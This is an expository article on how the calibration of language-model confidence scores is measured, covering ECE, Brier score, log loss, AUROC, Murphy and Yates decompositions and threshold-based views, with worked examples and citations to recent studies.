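# When calibration metrics disagree about whether a model got better

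## What confidence scores are and how they are graded

A language model can attach a confidence to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. People and programs use these numbers to decide which answers to rely on and which to check. Researchers use several measures to grade the numbers against whether the answers were correct, and these measures can disagree about the same model. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. On problems from the 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy then improved from 0.329 to 0.264, but the chance that a right answer carried a higher confidence than a wrong one worsened from 0.759 to 0.693.

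Both results come from the same answers and the same confidences. The difference lies in the formulas.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its own full response, then gives a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. Other researchers ask for the answer and the number at the same time. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) point out that stating a confidence adds only a few words to the output and requires no access to the model's internals. They also tried 17 ways of asking and found that the quality of the numbers depends heavily on the wording. A model can also express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "almost certainly", but someone has to convert them to numbers before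 grading them.

Another way to get a confidence score is to calculate it from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Both numbers measure how likely one particular wording is, but a correct answer can have many wordings. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of the token for "true" as the score.

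Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang changed only that text, keeping each answer and therefore its correctness fixed, across five models and four sets of questions. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

The last of the three ways is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, draw 16 answers per question, have a language model group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute

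confidence = (number of sampled answers that match this one) / (number of usable samples).

This method requires 16 answers instead of one. It also assumes, as Matta and colleagues state, that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world. A model that repeats the same mistake 16 times gets a confidence of 1.

A related method is easy to mistake for this one. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) sampled 20 programs per task and used the share that passed the tests as the confidence score. That share is the accuracy on the task, so the calibration error was necessarily near zero, and the score can't be computed for a task without already having the tests.

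The three methods can give very different results. Matta and colleagues applied all of them to one Qwen model and 1,500 short factual questions. The chance that a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one was 0.559 with stated confidence, 0.596 with P(True) and 0.825 with agreement among samples. A calibration grade therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence, and a comparison that changes both at once is hard to interpret.

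### What counts as correct

All the measures below require a label for each answer, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This works best for questions with a definite answer, and Yang and colleagues test only those, because an answer to a question like "Do bananas or apples taste better?" can't be marked right or wrong.

Even questions with definite answers need a marking rule. Kim and Kang tidy the text and accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, then repeat the analysis requiring an exact match. For computer code, Siddiq and colleagues run the program and count it as secure only if it passes all the functional tests and no test attack succeeds. A stricter rule changes some grades from 1 to 0, which makes the same confidence scores look more overconfident.

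Graders also have to decide how to score refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and treated each refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 0.25. The paper argues that dropping refusals would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. Matta and colleagues, by contrast, drop refusals.

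Finally, the confidence and the label must concern the same answer. Kim and Kang make this an explicit rule because an evaluator can mistakenly read the token probability of the reference answer while marking the model's own answer. In the prompt that had produced the model's answers, this mistake lowered the average token confidence by 0.458.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Suppose a model gives n answers. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i and yᵢ for its label, 1 or 0. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

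P(y = 1 given confidence p) = p.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of calibration, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

No finite test can check this condition at every p, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin k holds nₖ answers with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

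ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |cₖ − aₖ|.

Ten bins of equal width are common, though Yang and colleagues use 20, and the choice can affect the result.

A model can have a low ECE and still produce useless confidence scores. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer. Its ECE is exactly zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

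### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

It needs no bins, and lower is better. Its main attraction is that a model cannot expect to gain by stating anything other than the true probability. To see why, take an answer whose true probability of being correct is q, and let the model state p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is

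q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not involve p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. So the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when the stated probability is the true one. With q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.

Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and some sensible-looking scores lack it. For example, if the penalty were the distance |p − y|, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. A model that was 70% sure would then minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100%.

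The formula also gives a baseline. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states a confidence of 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested scored worse than that. They describe a lower Brier score as better calibration, which is a little loose, because the term q(1 − q) depends on how often the model is right. A model can therefore lower its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

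Log loss is the other proper score in wide use:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Under log loss, the expected penalty for one answer is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero again gives p = q. The two scores penalize confident mistakes very differently. For a wrong answer at 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under log loss. At 0.999, the Brier penalty is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log penalty has tripled to 6.91. At a confidence of exactly 1, the log penalty is infinite, so a single wrong answer makes the average infinite.

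### Ranking

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs. Take every pair of one correct answer i and one wrong answer j, and let

s(i, j) = 1 if pᵢ > pⱼ, ½ if pᵢ = pⱼ, and 0 if pᵢ < pⱼ.

AUROC is the average of s over all such pairs. A value of 1 means every correct answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

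AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that gave 0.02 to all its correct answers and 0.01 to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC, even though those numbers shouldn't be read as probabilities. AUROC and ECE can therefore rank two sets of confidence scores differently, even when the answers are the same. In Kim and Kang's averages, stated confidence had a worse ECE than token confidence after a bare question (0.433 against 0.309) but a better AUROC (0.702 against 0.568).

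### Measures of overconfidence

ECE treats confidence that is too high and confidence that is too low alike. Several other measures look at the dangerous direction. The simplest is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

Gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

A positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model whose confidence is 0.2 too high on half its answers and 0.2 too low on the other half has a gap of zero. Its ECE is 0.2 if the two halves fall in separate bins. The absolute value of the gap is never larger than the ECE, and when the two are equal, all the bins with errors are off in the same direction. Siddiq and colleagues found that the two were nearly equal, at about 0.46, when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, stated how likely its code was to be secure.

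Ma and colleagues use a one-sided version of ECE, the positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (nₖ / n) · (cₖ − aₖ), over bins with cₖ > aₖ.

By this formula, PCE is a part of ECE and cannot exceed it. Yet the paper reports a PCE of 0.370 and an ECE of 0.264 for the trained model on the 2024 competition problems. These figures must come from a different weighting or binning, perhaps one that divides by the number of answers in the overconfident bins alone. This makes the paper's PCE values hard to compare with its ECE values, though comparing PCE before and after training is still somewhat informative.

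One can also look at the mistakes alone. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, studied detectors that search computer logs for signs of failure, and computed the mean confidence on wrong answers:

Mean confidence on wrong answers = (sum of pᵢ over wrong answers) / (number of wrong answers).

In one of their experiments, accuracy was above 99.9% and both ECE and the Brier score were tiny, but the mean confidence on the remaining mistakes ranged from 0.90 to nearly 0.99. Both metrics average over all answers, so these few mistakes barely affected them. Still, high mean confidence on mistakes doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its mean confidence on mistakes is 0.9.

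Last comes the rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers at or above some threshold t:

Confident-error rate = (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ t and yᵢ = 0) / n.

Siddiq and colleagues set the confidence threshold t at 0.8, reasoning that developers tend to accept code at that level without further review. About 34% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure despite a stated confidence that high. The rate depends on whether the number of confident wrong answers is divided by the number of all answers, confident answers or wrong answers.

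### Ten answers, graded every way

In this example, a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the five at 0.9 are correct, and so are three of the five at 0.6. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.7. The last column of the table uses the same ten answers but replaces every confidence with 0.7.

| Measure | Working for the original confidences | Value | All at 0.7 |
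|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Log loss | (4 × 0.105 + 2.303 + 3 × 0.511 + 2 × 0.916) / 10 | 0.609 | 0.611 |
| AUROC | (8 + ½ × 10) / 21 | 0.619 | 0.5 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.75 − 0.70 | +0.05 | 0 |
| PCE | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
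| Confident errors at threshold 0.9 | one wrong answer at 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, so seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs, the wrong answer has it in three, and the other ten are ties.

Setting every confidence to 0.7 removes the calibration error, the gap and the one confident error. It also removes the only information about which answers were more likely to be right, so AUROC drops to chance and the two proper scores get slightly worse. Lowering the threshold for a confident error from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the original model's count from one to three.

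### Where the measures came from

Most methods for grading confidence scores began in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop US Weather Bureau forecasters from "hedging", or giving probabilities they didn't believe in order to score better. His score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern version. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19, whereas forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also warned that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often they are close to 0 or 1, as well as how well they match observed frequencies. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into separate terms for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

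*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced expected calibration error (ECE), computed with ten bins, and maximum calibration error, which reports only the worst bin. Both were intended for two-class problems. Two years later, Guo and colleagues brought ECE into deep learning and applied it to a network's confidence in whichever class it had chosen. They found that a modern 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old five-layer one but far more overconfident. They also found that late in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse.

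## Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A proper score rewards honest probabilities, but it combines several quantities in one number. A Brier score of 0.21 can come from a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or from a model whose confidence separates them fairly well but is too high throughout. Murphy's 1973 decomposition distinguishes these cases and explains most disagreements between ECE and the Brier score.

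### The three parts of the Brier score

Suppose a model uses only a few confidence levels, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For each level, let w be the share of answers at that level, p the confidence, and q the accuracy of those answers. The overall accuracy a is the weighted average Σwq, summed over the levels.

Start inside one level. A share q of its answers are correct and cost (1 − p)² each, and the rest cost p² each. The average cost is

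q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Averaging over the levels gives

Brier = Σw(p − q)² + Σwq(1 − q).

The last sum splits again. It equals a − Σwq². The spread of the accuracies around a is Σw(q − a)² = Σwq² − a², so Σwq² = a² + Σw(q − a)². Substituting this gives

Brier = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − a)² + a(1 − a),

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

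Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better, which makes the name confusing, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. It uses the confidences only to sort the answers into groups, so a model that was more confident on the answers it tended to get wrong could have high resolution, even though its AUROC would be below 0.5.

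The three parts can also be calculated from the Brier scores of three sets of confidences: the original set, a recalibrated set in which each p becomes the accuracy q at its level, and a constant set in which every answer gets a. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability is the original set's score minus the recalibrated set's score. Resolution is the constant set's score minus the recalibrated set's score, and uncertainty is the constant set's score. So reliability is how much perfect relabelling would lower the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the score is when recalibrated confidences follow the model's sorting of its answers than when every answer gets the average. With real data, where researchers have to group nearby confidences into bins, the three parts may not add up exactly to the Brier score.

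### Zero calibration error with a worse Brier score

In the next example, half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. The other half have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.4, so overall accuracy is 0.6. The table compares the original confidences with two altered versions, with the answers unchanged.

| Measure | Original (0.9 and 0.5) | Every confidence set to 0.6 | Each level set to its accuracy (0.8 and 0.4) |
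|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 0.619 | 0.673 | 0.587 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.5 | 0.708 |

Both changes bring ECE down to zero, so ECE can't distinguish them. Setting every confidence to 0.6 lowers the reliability term by 0.01 but also lowers resolution by 0.04, so the Brier score gets worse. Setting each confidence level to its own accuracy lowers the reliability term by the same 0.01 and leaves resolution unchanged, so the Brier score improves.

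The last column is also the best anyone can do by relabelling. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove that, of all rules for replacing an old confidence with a new one, returning the accuracy at each confidence level gives the lowest expected loss under any proper score. Relabelling can remove the reliability term but can't add resolution, and Zhu and Ebert tell weather forecasters the same about statistical correction.

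A forecast can have low resolution even when the information needed to separate the cases was available. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who says 90% for the first kind and 10% for the second would score 0.09. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, who give this example, call the 0.16 difference a grouping loss, because the constant forecast lumps together cases that the available facts could separate. Similarly, a language model may have information about its own correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

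### How ECE relates to the reliability term

When ECE uses the same levels as the split, it equals Σw|p − q|. The reliability term is Σw(p − q)², with squares in place of absolute values. Write g for the absolute gap |p − q| at a level. The variance of the gaps can't be negative, so

Σwg² − (Σwg)² ≥ 0, and therefore ECE ≤ √reliability.

ECE equals the square root of the reliability term when the gap is the same size at every level. That is why the original model in the table has an ECE of 0.10 and a reliability term of exactly 0.01. If the gaps vary in size, the square root of the reliability term is larger than ECE.

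ECE and the reliability term are zero together, but they can rank miscalibrated models differently. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 on every answer. Its ECE is 0.10 and its reliability term is 0.010. Another model is off by 0.4 on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its ECE is lower, at 0.08, but its reliability term is higher, at 0.032. The reliability term squares each gap, which gives more weight to large gaps even when they affect few answers.

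The bound also helps in reading published results, since many papers report ECE and the Brier score but not the split. The uncertainty term is a second reference point. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed reliability. In the paper's example, there are six equally common situations, and the chance of an event in each is 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55. The forecaster states the right probability in the first five and says 1 in the last. That one overconfident forecast raises reliability to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster does worse than someone who says 0.3 every time.

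Some language models state confidences that score much worse than a constant confidence equal to their accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence that the open model Qwen3-14B stated for its answers with the confidence estimated for the same answers by a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it answers. The model was right on 26.7% of the factual questions in EntityQuestions, so a constant confidence of 0.267 would have had a Brier score of about 0.196. The stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.455.

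The stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.812, so they did contain information about which answers were right. Their ECE was 0.529, so by the bound their reliability term was at least 0.28, and overconfidence accounts for most of the bad score. A relabelling fitted to these questions would have removed this overconfidence. The probe had an ECE of 0.014, an AUROC of 0.913 and a Brier score of 0.097, so it was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. (The model stated a usable number for only 90% of its answers, so the comparison is slightly uneven.) No order-preserving relabelling of the stated numbers could have produced the probe's higher AUROC, which suggests that some of the model's internal information about its answers was lost before it stated a confidence.

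### Log loss and the other proper scores

Log loss splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the accuracy q from the confidence p is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Let H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) be the entropy, which is the expected log loss of someone who states the true probability q. The average log loss at one level is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and this equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). Averaging over the levels, and using the fact that ΣwH(q) = H(a) − ΣwKL(q‖a), gives

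Log loss = ΣwKL(q‖p) − ΣwKL(q‖a) + H(a).

The parts are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the original model in the first table, they are 0.032, 0.086 and 0.673. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the log loss of 0.619.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper, but they can rank two wrong confidences differently. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares forecasts of 0 and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125. Under log loss, the forecast of 25% is better, because its expected penalty is about 0.40 while that of the forecast of 0 is infinite. A model that grades its own answers makes the equivalent of the forecast of 0 when it claims certainty about answers that are right 90% of the time.

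Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score has such a split, for any finite number of outcomes. (DeGroot and Fienberg had found a similar result for two outcomes in 1982.) Let s(p, q) be the expected score for stating p when the true probability is q. Define the entropy e(q) = s(q, q), which is the best expected score available, and the divergence d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q), which is the extra cost of stating p instead. The average score over the levels is then Σw e(q) + Σw d(p, q). For a fixed statement a, the expected score s(a, q) is linear in q, so its average over the levels is s(a, a) = e(a). It follows that

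Average score = Σw d(p, q) − Σw d(a, q) + e(a).

The Brier score has d(p, q) = (p − q)² and e(q) = q(1 − q). Log loss has KL(q‖p) and H(q).

Bröcker also worked out when all proper scores must agree. If you can imitate set B of confidences by relabelling those in set A or adding random noise to them, A has at least as much resolution as B under every proper score. This covers the constant confidence in the first table, because you can relabel both 0.9 and 0.5 as 0.6 but can't recover them from 0.6. When neither set can imitate the other, or when the confidences are miscalibrated, the ranking may depend on the score.

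Log loss and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders even when their ECE and Brier scores are equal. In this example, both models are right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated, so their ECE is zero. Model A gives half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. Model B gives a fifth of its answers a confidence of 1 and the rest 0.5. Both have a Brier score of 0.20, but log loss is better for B (0.555 against 0.587) and AUROC is better for A (0.708 against 0.667).

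All of these measures are valid. Someone who needs answers that are at least 95% likely to be right can use a fifth of B's answers and none of A's. Someone who wants to discard answers that are more likely wrong than right can discard half of A's and none of B's. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn to judge probabilities, makes the general point that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

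### Training changes the uncertainty term

The split came from weather forecasting, where competing forecasters predict the same weather. If it rains on 30% of days, the uncertainty term is 0.21 for every forecaster, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Merkle and Hartman therefore describe it as a property of the forecasting environment. Language models also share the same uncertainty term when they forecast the same set of outcomes outside themselves. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model predicted the same balanced set of outcomes, so the term was 0.25 for all of them.

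In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that images showed cancerous white blood cells. The researchers told them that half the cells in each phase would be cancerous. One group practised with an AI that gave cautious probabilities. When this group later worked without the AI, its reliability term had dropped from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution had risen by 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups. Because the uncertainty term hardly changed, the researchers could attribute the improvement mainly to less extreme judgments.

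When a model grades its own answers, the event it predicts is its own success, so the uncertainty term is a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. Two models that answer the same questions can therefore have different uncertainty terms, and so can one model before and after training. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the term as "inherent task unpredictability", which is a fair description for rain forecasts but not for self-assessment.

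The uncertainty term is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. If training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 50%, the term rises from 0.21 to 0.25. With reliability and resolution unchanged, the Brier score gets worse by 0.04, though the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct as well as it did before. If further training raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, the term falls to 0.09 and the Brier score improves by 0.16, again with no improvement in how well confidence predicts correctness.

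The effect can outweigh real progress. Merkle and Hartman point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can beat the other on both calibration and discrimination, but this assumes they share the same uncertainty term. In the next table, the model gives half its answers at each of two confidence levels, and training raises its accuracy from 30% to 50%.

| | Before training | After training |
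|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the two levels | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.40 |
| Accuracy at the two levels | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.619 | 0.650 |
| Reliability | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Log loss | 0.610 | 0.653 |

The trained model is more accurate, better calibrated and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Both proper scores are worse.

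The Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 because a model's successes are harder to predict when it is right half the time than when it usually fails. The model's self-knowledge improved, even though its score got worse.

Reporting resolution instead of the whole score doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Resolution can't exceed a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 95% of the time has a resolution of at most 0.0475, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is one reason rankings of models with different accuracies are hard to interpret.

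### Why a lower Brier score doesn't mean better calibration

The formula means that a Brier score can fall without any improvement in calibration, if resolution rises or accuracy moves further from 50%. Researchers still often treat a lower score as evidence of better calibration, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did. Hoessly lists this belief among the common misconceptions about the score in medicine and gives an example from simulated health data. A predictor of osteoporosis that overstated every person's risk by 0.1 had a lower median Brier score (0.064) than a predictor of smoking that gave everyone's exact risk (0.168). About 7% of people in the data had osteoporosis and 26% smoked, so the outcomes differed in how predictable they were.

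Yang and colleagues made the same correction for language models. They tested ways to ask a model for its confidence, and split the Brier score of the stated confidences into reliability, resolution and uncertainty for each question set, model and prompt. The uncertainty term followed accuracy, as it must by definition. Resolution was generally low, because most models gave nearly all their answers similar confidences. It rose slightly with a prompt that combined several techniques, including examples and a fuller explanation of what the confidence should mean. A low Brier score from these models would therefore be weak evidence that their stated confidences help to pick out mistakes.

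They also found that larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were more accurate, and much less because they had become less overconfident. The reliability term therefore needs careful interpretation too. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and training raises its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, its reliability term falls from 0.09 to 0.01 even though its stated confidence stays the same. Its confidence does match its accuracy better, but the model hasn't learned anything about when it is likely to be wrong. Resolution shows this because it is zero both before and after training. It therefore helps to publish the parts of the score separately, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does for models' ratings of their own confidence, ability and effort.

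### Yates's covariance split

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates published a different split, which works directly from the individual answers and needs no levels or bins. The mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to the difference between confidence and label gives

Brier = Var(p) + a(1 − a) − 2Cov(p, y) + (mean confidence − a)².

Here p is the confidence in each answer and y is its label. The last term is the square of the overconfidence gap. The covariance equals a(1 − a) times the difference between mean confidence on correct answers and on wrong ones. For the original model in the first table, mean confidence is 0.767 on correct answers and 0.600 on wrong ones, so the covariance is 0.24 × 0.167 = 0.04. The score is 0.04 + 0.24 − 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.21, as before.

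This adds to Murphy's split a way to detect wasted variation in confidence. If a model's confidences range widely but have little to do with which answers are right, Var(p) is large, the covariance is small, and the score gets worse. Merkle and Hartman describe how Yates divided Var(p) into the minimum needed for a given covariance and the excess, which is the scatter among answers with the same outcome. This matters for language models because Yang and colleagues use the variance of stated confidences to measure how informative they are. That variance equals resolution when a model is perfectly calibrated, but in a miscalibrated model the two can differ, and some of the variance may be noise.

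Var(p) is not something to minimize on its own, and Yates warned about this himself. A constant confidence brings it to zero, but the covariance then drops to zero as well. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rearranges the formula to avoid the trap. Writing σₚ and σᵧ for the standard deviations of the confidences and the labels,

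Brier = (σₚ − σᵧ)² + 2(σₚσᵧ − Cov(p, y)) + (mean confidence − a)².

None of these terms can be negative, and all three are zero only when the model gives a confidence of 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. A calibrated model that gives some answers a confidence between 0 and 1 will have confidences that vary less than the labels do, so a positive first term isn't evidence of miscalibration. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the last term, so checking calibration at each confidence level requires Murphy's reliability term.

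## How a score can improve while confident errors increase

Suppose someone accepts a model's answers without checking whenever its confidence is 0.95 or higher. Wrong answers in that range matter most to this person because nobody will catch them. Training can make these mistakes more common while ECE and the Brier score both improve. This can happen because the measures penalize a confident mistake by very different amounts, and each averages that penalty with the results for all the other answers.

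### The penalty for one wrong answer

A wrong answer at confidence c adds c² to the sum behind the Brier score and −ln(1 − c) to the sum behind log loss. ECE has no fixed penalty, because it averages within bins before comparing confidence with accuracy. Multiplying out its formula gives

ECE = (1/n) Σ over bins |Σ over answers in the bin (pᵢ − yᵢ)|.

Inside a bin, a wrong answer at confidence c adds c to the inner sum, and a right answer at the same confidence subtracts 1 − c. One wrong answer at 0.99 therefore adds at most 0.99/n to ECE, and 99 right answers at 0.99 cancel it completely, as they should in a calibrated model. But right answers at 0.91 in the same bin also cancel it, and 11 of them are enough. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) mention this cancellation as a known weakness of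 ECE. If a bin is underconfident overall, one more wrong answer can lower ECE.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. A model that claims 0.55 and is right half the time makes 1.1 times as many errors as it implied. A model that claims 0.95 and is right 90% of the time makes twice as many. They propose the calibrated size ratio (CSR), which divides each error by the error rate that its confidence implied:

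CSR = (1/n) Σ over wrong answers 1/(1 − pᵢ).

At confidence level p with accuracy q, each answer contributes (1 − q)/(1 − p) on average. This is 1 when q = p, so a calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, and overconfidence raises it.

The table shows what one wrong answer contributes under each measure, before dividing by n.

| Measure | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
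| ECE (at most) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| CSR | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Confident errors at threshold 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 increases its Brier penalty by 21%, doubles its log penalty and multiplies its CSR penalty by ten. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and training removes a fifth of its errors but raises every confidence to 1, its Brier score still improves.

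### Proper scores as averages over decision thresholds

The Brier score and log loss correspond to different assumptions about how people will use the confidences. Suppose a user accepts every answer with a confidence of at least t and rejects the rest. The penalty is t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. At t = 0.95, the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is therefore 19 times the penalty for rejecting a right one.

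With these costs, t is the best place to draw the line. If an answer has a true probability q of being right, accepting it costs t(1 − q) on average and rejecting it costs (1 − t)q. Accepting is cheaper exactly when q is above t. The user's average loss is

L(t) = t × (share of answers that are wrong with p ≥ t) + (1 − t) × (share that are right with p < t).

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds:

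Score = ∫₀¹ w(t) L(t) dt, where w(t) is never negative.

The familiar penalties follow from this formula. A wrong answer at confidence c costs t at every threshold up to c and nothing at higher thresholds. A right answer costs 1 − t at every threshold above c. So

penalty if wrong = ∫₀ᶜ t w(t) dt, and penalty if right = ∫ᶜ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt,

where the second integral runs from c to 1. Setting w(t) = 2 gives c² and (1 − c)², which is the Brier score. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) cancels one factor in each integral. What remains is the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is −ln(1 − c), and the integral of 1/t from c to 1, which is −ln c. Together they make up log loss.

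(Papers handle the factor of 2 differently. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use a weight of 1 and get half the usual Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state that the Brier score equals the plain average of the threshold losses, but with the costs they define, that average is also half the score. Neither choice affects a ranking.)

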